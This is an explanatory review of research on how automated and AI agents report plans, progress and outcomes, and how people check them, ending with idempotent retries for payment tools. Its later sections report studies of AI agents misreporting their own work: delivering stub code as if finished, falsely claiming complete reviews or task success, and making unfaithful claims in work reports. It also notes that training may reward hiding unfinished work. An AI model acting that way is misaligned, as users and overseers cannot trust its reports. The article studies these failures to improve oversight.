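Stowers and colleagues then separated the forecasts from their uncertainty by comparing a display of the plan and reasoning with one that added forecasts and one that added both. Students again made the best decisions with the most information. According to Barnes and colleagues, the improvement was clearest in correct rejections, though correct acceptances showed the same trend. This seems reasonable because uncertainty can alert people to weaknesses in a plan that otherwise looks good. Workload did not rise, but students took longer to respond.

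Barnes and colleagues write that displaying uncertainty did not significantly improve trust ratings in this experiment, while the 2018 review reports that trust in the agent's ability to analyse information rose with transparency. The two accounts may describe different parts of the questionnaire.

Each display in the two experiments kept everything from the previous one, so neither experiment tested a forecast without reasons, which Chen and colleagues thought might be enough for an operator in a hurry. The researchers measured which plan the students chose, but not whether the students asked for updates once the vehicles had set off.

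### A robot that displays its view of its teammate

The Army also studied a simulated robot that carried supplies alongside a squad. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, which the 2018 review describes, participants watched for threats while following the robot's display. Each person used four versions of the display, ranging from basic information to reasons, forecasts and uncertainty. Participants answered questions about the robot's reasoning and future state more accurately when the display included forecasts than when it gave reasons without them. They also trusted the robot more, and their workload did not differ. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit, unlike in the vehicle-planning experiments.

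Making an agent more transparent does not always improve its operators' performance. RoboLeader's users made worse decisions when they learned the age of its information. Chen, Barnes and colleagues write that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent, but their summary of the squad-robot and vehicle-planning research leaves out RoboLeader, and the squad-robot results were mostly about what people knew rather than what they decided.

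The squad robot also displayed its perception of what its human teammates were doing. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea in a study with 32 participants. Each participant watched the area outside a building while a simulated robot searched inside. One panel showed the robot's goal, priority and expected loss, and a panel below showed its understanding of the participant's goal, priority and potential loss. The second panel could let a person notice a misunderstanding before the robot acts on it.

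When the robot identified somebody in the area, it asked the participant whether its assessment was correct. A participant who answered no could choose an explanation from a list. The researchers compared a directive style of communication with a nondirective one, during busy and quiet periods. Participants' performance depended more on how busy they were than on the robot's style, though style had some effect on response time and workload. The researchers didn't vary the panels in the robot's interface, so the study can't show whether the panels helped.

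The same report describes a 2003 experiment by Fong and colleagues in which participants guided a robot through a congested area, and the person and the robot could each question the other. Most people answered the robot's questions, but nobody asked it any. They said they could infer its state from its performance, although their answers also revealed misconceptions about how it worked. People who can watch a robot can easily check for themselves what it is doing, so asking it may well be redundant. The result might not hold for a robot that is out of sight.

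### Spoken reports in a fishing game

People can skim or ignore a written explanation, but a spoken one takes up time in which they may need to talk. Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, tested spoken reports in a Navy-funded study that ran from January to March 2020. The Navy was considering agents that would play crew members in training for its P-8A patrol aircraft. Instructors often play these roles while running the simulation and assessing students. Agents could take over the roles, but instructors would then have to keep track of the agents.

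Forty-five members of the public played a fishing game designed to resemble the aircraft's work. They gave spoken commands to two drones and listened to reports from three others. If a drone could not drop its line, the least detailed report was "Error". A more detailed one was "Error, Deployment", and the fullest was "Error, Deployment, out of spotted bait". The more detailed versions also gave more information about the drones' other transmissions, such as where they came from.

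These error messages report outcomes, so the study is closer to the problem of unreported actions than the experiments on plans are. But every player learned that the command had failed. Bond and colleagues varied how much the drones reported about a failure and did not test drones that reported nothing.

Players who got the fullest reports rated their workload significantly higher than those who got the least detailed ones, particularly for mental demand and time pressure. Bond and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Fishing accuracy, situation awareness and trust did not differ significantly. They suspect that players had to listen to a constant stream of long reports and wait for a gap before they could give a command. Reports that users did not ask for can therefore take up their time, much as redundant queries do.

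With only 14 to 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Players who got the least detailed reports did use more fishing supplies, perhaps because they kept trying without knowing what had gone wrong. But Bond and colleagues did not count repeat commands, and their statistical test seems to compare averages for the game's five rounds instead of individual players.

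The researchers counted how often players asked them for a reminder of the commands. Players who had written their own commands asked 1.1 times on average, compared with 3.1 times for those who had to use a fixed set. These requests were about how to address the drones, not what the drones had done. The difference may be exaggerated, because all six excluded participants came from the group that wrote its own commands.

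Bond and colleagues recommend keeping spoken reports brief, or letting users choose the amount of detail, until there is more research. Letting users choose seems better than always leaving out the cause, since a player who hears "out of spotted bait" knows what to change, while one who hears "Error" may repeat the failed attempt. Instructors might also need different details than the players, who were directing drones, because instructors would listen mainly to follow the exercise and judge a student.

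## How people check on AI agents

The Army's agents displayed a plan and waited for a person to accept or reject it. A commercial AI agent may take dozens of steps before its user looks at anything. This kind of agent is built on a learned model and uses software tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, to carry out tasks of several steps.

Studies from 2026 suggest that users often check these agents too little, and that many of their checks could not have found the problem. Researchers in one study counted checks, and one company counted approvals and interruptions. None of them counted how often users asked an agent questions that weren't worth asking, so over-querying by users is still only an inference. There is better evidence that agents make redundant requests for users' permission.

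### Before, during and after a run

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a club's billing program handle refunds. Before the agent starts, she may see and approve a plan. Afterwards, she usually gets a summary, the changed files and perhaps some test results. The summary is an outcome report, which she can check against the files if she knows what to look for.

What users see while an agent is working depends on the product. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) tested two general-purpose agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Manus outlined its steps, showed a live view of the computer it was controlling and wrote a detailed log. Operator had a plainer chat window with a preview of the browser. In both, the user could take over the computer and then hand it back.

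The 31 participants had never used such agents. In hour-long video sessions, each attempted two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, while thinking aloud. Fourteen ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. When this happened, Operator generally froze and displayed no error message. Many participants didn't realise anything had gone wrong, while others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves.

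When progress stopped, the interviewer asked participants what they thought was happening, which probably made them notice more than they would have alone. The study therefore can't show how long people would otherwise have waited, or whether they would have repeated the command.

Some participants wanted only the final result, while others wanted progress reports so that they could supervise. People in both groups had trouble with the logs, which buried the important steps among minor ones. Manus accepted messages during a run, but some participants did not notice the invitation to send them or feared that a message would make the agent lose its place. People who think a question may ruin the work may not ask it, even when the answer would be useful.

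An agent can also finish a run without doing the work. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. They used a language model to select and code 73,093 first-person posts and comments from January to April 2026, and read 240 excerpts closely themselves. One user complained that free models would quietly deliver a stub (placeholder code that does nothing useful) and move on. Because an empty run looked like a successful one, users went back to verifying the work. Another user kept approving a plan that the agent never started, in effect repeating the command. These accounts show that these things happen but not how often, since one person can write many posts and people may post mainly when pleased or annoyed.

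### Checks that could not find the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured checking directly. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of automatic checks in two others, and had a silent defect in the remaining two, where it was wrong but still passed. Participants had to pass the automatic checks before handing in their work, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

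One task involved a running total of a member's approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The faulty code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this error. Testing one approved charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero but the code would return the full charge.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects. They traced how far each participant got.

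| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made a check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28 (39%). In five cases, they misread evidence that was in front of them, much like the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments who opened the right readings without taking them in.

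In 23 cases, the additional checks were generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code. Rerunning an example that has already passed is redundant if it would pass with or without the defect. Asking the agent to check its own work may find a problem, but it is not an independent check. A person can therefore check too much and too little in the same task, by running tests that reveal nothing and omitting the one that would reveal the defect. This is an inference from the relevance of the checks, because Dissanayake and colleagues did not compare the effort each check took with its likely benefit. Participants also can't be sure which tests will be wasted if they don't know where the defect is.

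Participants were usually confident even when the defect remained, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 tasks (79%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

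After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had actually performed. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, while the share of tasks with at least one additional check stayed at about 92%. Simply counting checks would not have revealed this improvement. The checks had become better targeted, though participants may have learned from the results or just from practice.

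### When a failure prompts the wrong check

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, which may be too strong. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The published numbers are also inconsistent, because the 40% success rate reported for the same 35 tasks implies 14 fixes instead of 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's success rate doubles. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after the visible failure in a round than on those that came before it. But this is a weak test, because everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first round by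 the time they started the second.

The result also differs from what Manzey and colleagues found with older automation. In their study, students kept checking almost everything for the rest of the session after one early failure. Those students had learned which readings would confirm each diagnosis, whereas the programmers had to work out for themselves what might be wrong. That may be harder to keep doing after the agent gets something right.

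People also learn less from a failure when they can't tell what caused it. Suppose the club uses one agent to collect charges and another to calculate bills, and a member complains weeks later that her bill is too high. The programmer has good reason to investigate, but may not know which agent to check. If the first agent lost a refund, the programmer could spend as much time on the second agent's calculations as on the first agent's work, find nothing, and even conclude that the bill is right.

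In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) looked for this kind of mistake in a naval battle game. They analysed data from 26 people, who each played six games of up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's. The player made the decision. Players could see a running score, but it did not show which earlier decision had caused a loss.

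The timing of the defence mattered most. Players tended to score higher when they sent defenders late and gradually, although the defence adviser favoured sending them immediately and all together. The timing of attacks mattered less, but after bad games, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they left their defence unchanged. Players who changed their overall strategy after heavy losses tended to become more cautious, which was often the wrong change.

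Parakh and Feigh conclude from changes in play that players often blamed the wrong adviser. They partly acknowledge another possible explanation. Players may have correctly seen that their defence was failing but chosen a poor remedy, holding back attacking aircraft as a reserve. The main analysis of attack timing also included only pairs of games in which the defence strategy stayed the same, so by itself it can't show how often players neglected the defence. A second analysis that allowed some changes in defence found the same shift to later attacks.

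The frozen Operator sessions are a simpler example. A participant who blames her own security settings will check those settings, when in fact a website has blocked the agent. An error message naming the website would direct her to the actual problem, but one saying only that the task had failed might not.

### Routine verification and distrust

Some people check because they doubt a particular answer, and others because checking is part of how they work. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students and frequent chatbot users. Of these, 67.3% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. Their trust was moderate, averaging 3.20 out of 5. The survey was about chatbots, which answer questions but do not necessarily act on the user's behalf.

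Pyae found no detectable link between how much people trusted chatbots and how much they reported checking the output (r = 0.01). Most said they always verified certain kinds of output, including facts (68%) and numbers (52%). Their checking seems to be more a habit for particular kinds of work than a sign that they distrust the chatbot.

The survey does not rule out a weak link between trust and verification. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04. The survey also measured trust and verification with one question each, which tends to make weak relationships harder to detect. People may report more checking than they do, since it sounds responsible. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did usually check something, but they often didn't check what mattered.

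Usage data avoid the problem of self-report but have others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full auto-approve to let it work without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

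Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, because someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt. But people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, so the comparison doesn't show how any one user changed.

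Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Some of these users probably faced the same uncertainty as the office worker with the blank form, but they interrupted the agent rather than querying it, and the category also includes agents that were visibly doing too much. Claude, the model behind Claude Code, classified the reasons, and the researchers could not inspect the underlying data themselves because of privacy rules.

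Whether a user approves each action individually is not a reliable sign of trust in an agent. A user who does may have kept the default setting, and one who turns approvals off may still be watching closely.

### Redundant questions from the agent

Agents also ask their users questions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to request approval. Anthropic says some of the questions may be unnecessary.

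Agents can annoy users as much by asking too few questions as by asking too many. One of Shome and colleagues' participants lost trust in an agent because it planned a trip without asking what kind of hotel room they wanted. Operator, by contrast, repeatedly asked people making slides to take over and sign in to Google Slides. One of them felt the agent was handing the job back before it had produced anything.

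Ma and colleagues found similar objections to requests for permission. An OpenClaw user complained that the agent kept asking for permission to do things the user had already told it to do, and took this as a sign that something was set up wrong. Another had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step because the approval dialogs never appeared where they should have. By contrast, users valued limits they could set before a run and results they could review afterwards. One let the agent handle outgoing messages by itself, with the single fixed rule that "nothing sends without a human".

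Ma and colleagues distinguish a gate, which is a limit set in advance, from a record that the user can read later and a request that needs an answer during the run. The distinction is useful, but the evidence for people's preferences is thin, since it comes from a close reading of about 40 excerpts on reviewing and controlling the agent. People evidently don't object to approval as such, because in the full set of posts, those about approvals and other points of human control were more favourable than average. The language model judged that 68% of them described support for something the user valued, compared with 55% of all posts.

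Usage data suggest that many permission prompts accomplish little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts.

The company also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

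Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer with a real database. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Simon Willison, an independent software developer and blogger, nonetheless agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe.

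A permission prompt can be redundant even when mistakes take a long time to repair. In an invented example, reading a prompt properly takes 10 seconds, and one command in 1,000 would do damage that takes an hour to repair. Careful reading then saves at most 3.6 seconds per prompt on average, so the prompt isn't worth showing. If the damage would take ten hours to repair, a reader who caught every dangerous command would save an average of 36 seconds per prompt. A reader who caught only 13.6% of them would save about 5 seconds, which is again less than the reading takes.

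It therefore makes sense to reserve approval prompts for the few actions that could do serious harm, such as deleting a database or messaging a customer. Fewer prompts might also help people pay attention to each one. But Anthropic's testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so fewer prompts alone would probably not make human review reliable.

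## Progress and outcome reports from AI agents

An agent that asks for fewer approvals has to keep its user informed in some other way. It can work silently until the end, send short progress reports, display a full record of its actions, summarise the result as a checklist, or attach evidence to its final report. In experiments from 2026, progress reports made waiting more pleasant, but people given a full record or a checklist still missed many errors.

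These experiments mainly measured ratings, times, accuracy and undo operations, not how often users asked an agent what it had done. A study of real programming sessions came closer to measuring this by counting the messages that users sent after challenging a false report, but those messages included corrections and other feedback as well as questions.

### One trip, five kinds of report

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a train to Edinburgh on Friday and a hotel for two nights, for at most £300 in total. While the agent works, she may wonder whether it has stopped. Afterwards, she needs to know whether it made both bookings and what it decided for her, such as choosing a room she can't cancel.

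| What the traveller gets | Is it still working? | What did it decide for her? | Is the trip booked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message at the end | Unknown until then | Only what the message mentions | The agent claims so |
| Short progress reports | Yes, while they keep coming | Some decisions, as the agent makes them | The agent claims so |
| Full record of actions | Yes | Probably in the record, among many other steps | The agent claims so, and screenshots may confirm it |
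| Checklist at the end | Unknown until then | Whatever assumptions the agent lists | The agent ticks a box |
| Final report with confirmations from the hotel and railway | Unknown until then | Whatever the confirmations cover, such as dates and refund terms | Yes, according to the companies that took the bookings |

Only the last design answers her most important question with information from someone other than the agent. But it tells her nothing during the wait, so a product might combine it with progress reports. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how much commercial agents differ in what they report while working. Cursor, a coding agent, reports almost nothing until it has finished, while Manus describes each step. Perplexity, a search service, previews its steps but does not show the intermediate results.

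### Updates every five seconds

Kirmayr and colleagues compared silence and progress reports from a voice assistant in a car mock-up. The 45 participants, all from one car company, read requests aloud to the assistant. One request was for a route to a contact's address, with a charging stop if the battery would run low.

The silent version acknowledged the request with a clicking sound and the text "I am planning...", then gave no more information until its final answer. The other version announced a step or a result about every five seconds ("I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts") and ended with a shorter summary. Each task took 26 or 45 seconds, the same in both versions. Every participant tried both versions, with and without a simple lane-keeping task that stood in for driving.

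Participants rated the assistant with updates about 1.2 points faster than the silent one on a seven-point scale, although both took exactly the same time. They also trusted it 0.3 points more, again out of seven. They rated their workload about 4 points lower out of 100, mainly because they felt less frustrated. The silent assistant seemed slower on the longer task (3.6) than on the shorter one (4.1), but the difference was smaller with updates (5.0 and 5.2).

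The lower workload seems to contradict Bond and colleagues, whose players found the fullest spoken reports the most demanding, but the two tasks differed. In their fishing game, longer reports added detail and competed with the players' own spoken commands. The car assistant mostly spread the same information over a longer period, and participants did not need to speak while they listened. Some said one long answer at the end was harder to absorb.

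Kirmayr and colleagues recommend updates with real content over cues such as "working on it". This is sensible, since a driver who hears the wrong address can correct it before the route is ready. But they did not test such cues, and because their assistant followed a script in which every task succeeded, the study can't show whether updates help users catch mistakes.

*DroidRetriever* (Bian, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks up information across the apps on a phone and reports its progress on a dashboard. This may suit a traveller who does not want to listen to updates for ten minutes. The dashboard lists the sub-tasks for each app and maps the pages the agent has visited, and the user can take over at any point. When the agent reaches a login page or a risky screen, it pauses and the phone vibrates.

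In one example, a shopper asks an agent for the earliest pickup time at a nearby cookie shop and puts her phone away. The phone vibrates when one delivery app requires her to log in. She logs in and hands control back to the agent, whose final report gives a pickup time and links to the screenshot it came from. The agent interrupts her only once, when it can't continue without her.

Bian and colleagues tested the system on 35 tasks in 24 apps, and 51 people took part in their studies. They report that the system better covered the information people wanted, lowered their workload, and made them feel better informed and more in control. Feeling better informed does not necessarily mean noticing more errors.

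### Long records and short checklists

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies that directly tested how well people find an agent's errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an interface that displays every action of a web-browsing agent in text, with summaries and screenshots.

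In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, the log listed three items as added to a restaurant order, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. A full record may contain the same errors as a short report because the agent writes both.

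Participants also found the record repetitive and hard to return to after looking away. The researchers therefore designed three shorter summaries of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
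|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The checklist did best but took longest. But each summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of these differences. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart emphasizes the process without showing how well the agent carried out each step.

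Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that participants went back to the full record eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the linked text. These were checks rather than queries, and they were not independent because the agent had produced the record.

The last study added the checklist to the full record, with links between them, and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants judged two right and two wrong answers with each display.

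| | Ordinary record | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The apparent gain in accuracy was two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers with the checklist. The checklist therefore did not help them find more errors. It may have helped them find errors faster, but with so few participants the data are also compatible with no effect on speed.

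The rise in confidence is more worrying because the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. The Edinburgh traveller might see a tick beside "under £300" because the agent had overlooked a booking fee. Participants could use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which is an independent check but saves little work. Three suggested a chat window for asking the agent to justify itself. The experimental display had none, so the researchers could not count such questions.

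### Why a completion message can be wrong

The model that did the work usually writes the report on it. If it misread a calendar and booked Saturday instead of Friday, it will probably report that it booked Friday. It may also describe a step that it planned but never took. Training may also contribute to inaccurate reports, since a model rewarded for work that looks complete may learn to hide what it left unfinished.

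Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' reports with logs of what the agents had opened. They gave 12 models up to five long review jobs each, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. They asked each agent in its prompt to report how it had scoped the review. Each job's files were short enough for every model to process together. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

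The agents left at least one file uncovered in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). They falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs, did not disclose the gap in another 213, and admitted it in the remaining 152. Even if every agent that covered all its files also claimed to have done so, more than half of the claims of a complete review would have been false.

Counting only false statements would miss reports that don't mention a gap in the work. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 8 of its 100 runs, but it did not disclose the gap in 54. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap (25 times) or falsely denied it (36 times).

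The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had reviewed everything. These were long jobs that encourage skimming, so the rates may not apply to shorter tasks such as booking a hotel.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers tasks closer to the traveller's. It includes results from AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated personal apps and a database records what they changed. Among agent designs that announce when they have finished, false claims of success accounted for 75.8% of failures. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%. Some agents claimed to be done after looking at the data without changing anything.

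A claim of success from such an agent would not establish that the action succeeded. In the meeting-room example, where one booking in ten fails and a failure wastes an hour, if an agent claims success after 75.8% of its failures, a booking it reports as successful has a 7.8% chance of having failed. A two-minute independent check would save 4.7 minutes on average.

False reports are also common in ordinary programming. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). They counted claims that went beyond the agent's records as well as claims the records contradicted, so some of the unfaithful claims may have been true.

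In one session, a user reported that some database tables were missing. The agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each began with a comment. The agent found this only after the user challenged it.

Yang, He and colleagues followed 286 cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. These figures do not measure over-querying, because the users had good reason to ask and the researchers did not compare these cases with what users do after accurate reports. The cases also leave out false claims that nobody noticed.

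Users may not learn to discount false reports if they never find out what happened. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant that was always wrong was as persuasive as one that was always right when participants weren't shown the correct answers. The study concerned advice, but users may also get no feedback on an agent's report until it is too late, as when a traveller discovers at the hotel desk that her booking is missing.

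### Evidence from outside the agent

A confirmation email from the hotel is better evidence than the agent's message, because it comes from the system that holds the booking. The traveller should open the email herself, since an agent that misreports a booking could also misquote the confirmation. She also has to compare it with what she asked for, because the agent may have booked Saturday when she wanted Friday.

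Test results have the same limitation. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants found that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. The agent may also have run the tests before its last change. Yang, He and colleagues list misattributed evidence among their four categories of unfaithful claim.

They also built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's commands and their results. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed false reports and false alarms. The same model scored about 80% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The detector could spare users from reading long records, but it relies on those records, so it could not detect that a hotel had cancelled a booking after the agent finished.

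*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype for agents that operate ordinary software through the screen. TaskVM displays the value the user wants beside the value the application currently shows, and lets the user mark things that must not change. For example, a traveller might see "Friday" as the desired arrival date and "Saturday" as the observed one, and mark an existing dinner reservation as protected. Before the task counts as done, a separate verifier checks the applications again using fresh screenshots.

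TaskVM also classifies actions by whether the user can recover from them. The agent can clear a draft form completely. It can't unsend a mistaken message, but it can send a correction. It may have no way to reverse a payment. The display shows these differences before the user tries to undo anything.

In an automated test of 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from the screen and 17 for one that planned first. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. Yang, Pu and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier and the agent that did the work could misread a screen in the same way because they ran on the same model.

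Thirty-seven people then supervised recorded runs with TaskVM and with an ordinary chat window beside the agent's screen. They rated their trust at 5.5 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.4 with chat, and their control over recovery at 5.6 and 4.6. Eleven people used the rollback function a total of 17 times with TaskVM, while two people used it a total of four times with chat. Participants also rated their workload lower with TaskVM, but the difference was not statistically significant.

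Participants also had to intervene to correct the agent's course, and 18 of 35 scored interventions succeeded with each interface. But 36 of the 37 people succeeded with exactly one interface, and the other succeeded with neither. Yang, Pu and colleagues attribute this to individual behaviour, which seems unlikely because a capable person should often succeed with both. Something else, such as the assignment of tasks, may have determined who passed, so the equal totals are weak evidence of whether TaskVM helps.

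There is also only weak evidence that TaskVM made people better at judging what the agent had done, though it clearly raised their trust. When asked about the state of the task, participants were about 70% confident with either interface. They answered every question correctly in 12 of 21 cases with TaskVM and 9 of 20 with chat.

### What to report and what to leave out

Reports take time to read, even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the traveller's agent takes 40 steps and she needs five seconds to read about each. Reading about them all would take 200 seconds. If one trip in ten contains an error that would lose her 30 minutes, this would save her at most 180 seconds on average, less than the time she spent reading. Four well-chosen reports would take 20 seconds to read and, even if they revealed only half of the errors, would save her 90 seconds on average.

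An agent could usefully tell its user about changes that affect her, failures, and decisions she might want to make herself. For example, it could report that it has bought a non-refundable ticket for the 10:00 train, that the payment for the hotel failed, or that every room within her budget is three miles from the station. It need not tell her about each page it opens, and can record such routine steps in a log. Smashing Magazine's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* (2026) similarly proposes that designers and engineers review an agent's decisions together and choose which ones to display based on their impact and risk.

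People in the car study wanted much the same. They were happy for the assistant to choose a fast-food stop by itself, but wanted it to check with them about contacts and emails. Many also wanted a way to mute it. Some Magentic-UI users liked clarifying questions but preferred to get them all in one interruption.

When an agent reports only exceptions, the user cannot tell from its silence whether it is working normally or has stopped. A dashboard like DroidRetriever's can solve this without sending more messages, since the user can check it when she wants to. A harder problem is that an agent cannot report an exception it does not recognise. The agent that estimated the aquarium's youth price, for example, might not have counted its guess as a decision worth reporting.

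Kirmayr and colleagues suggest starting with detailed updates and cutting them back as the assistant proves reliable. Their participants liked this idea, as long as the detail returned for unfamiliar or important tasks. But users may be poor judges of an agent's reliability. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people reported more trust in the system after using it and checked fewer intermediate results in the second half of a session. An agent that falsely reports success will seem reliable to anyone who has stopped checking, so it would be safer to reduce the detail only after independent checks have confirmed many of its results.

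## AI agents that call silent tools

In this section, the silent system is a software tool, such as a payment service, and its user is an AI agent. If the agent never finds out what its actions did, it can't report accurately to its own user. Researchers can count an agent's repeated calls directly from its logs, but most of the studies below count duplicated effects, such as a second payment, and only a few assess whether a query was redundant.

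### A payment with no reply

Suppose the Edinburgh traveller's agent has to pay the hotel an £80 deposit. It sends a request to a payment service, the service moves the money, and the reply gets lost. After 30 seconds, the agent's software reports a timeout. The agent would see the same timeout if the request had never reached the service. If it sends the request again, the hotel gets £160. But if the request had never arrived and the agent gave up, the hotel would get nothing and might release the room.

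If 1% of requests and 1% of replies get lost, then out of 10,000 payments, 100 requests never arrive and 99 of the other 9,900 lose their reply. The agent gets 199 timeouts, and about half the time the payment has gone through. An agent that always retries would pay twice in those cases.

The agent can instead ask the service for a list of recent payments. This status query changes nothing, like the military follow-up code used to check on an order without placing another. Because resending the request has an even chance of making a second £80 payment, the query is worth making.

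Checking for the payment before retrying doesn't help if the first request is only slow. Suppose the service takes 90 seconds to move the money. An agent that checks after 40 seconds finds no payment and sends another request, and both go through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't prevent this unless the delay has a known limit. If the first request never arrived, the agent must eventually resend it to complete the payment. Until a delayed request takes effect, the agent can't distinguish it from one that never arrived, so with a long enough delay the agent will pay twice.

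Sometimes an action's outcome is not yet available even from the best source. *FinalityBench* (2026) includes pairs of simulated payments that look identical. An authoritative status query returns "unknown" for both, although one will settle and the other will fail. Querying again immediately would probably be redundant, and the best first step may be to wait in both cases.

### Making a repeat harmless

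A more reliable remedy is a unique request key, which engineers call an idempotency key. (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.) With a key, the payment goes as follows:

1. The agent's software creates a key, say K417, before the first attempt and stores it with the payment details.
2. The agent sends the request with the key. The service pays the hotel £80 and records K417 with the result.
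3. The reply gets lost, so the agent sends the same request with the same key.
4. The service finds K417 in its records, moves no money and returns the stored result.

If the first request never arrived, the service finds no record of K417 and makes the payment. If the first request is still in progress, the service has to treat the second as part of the same payment. The agent can therefore resend the request without knowing which case applies. The reply should be a receipt that reports the outcome, the amount, the payee and a transaction number that the traveller can check against her bank statement.

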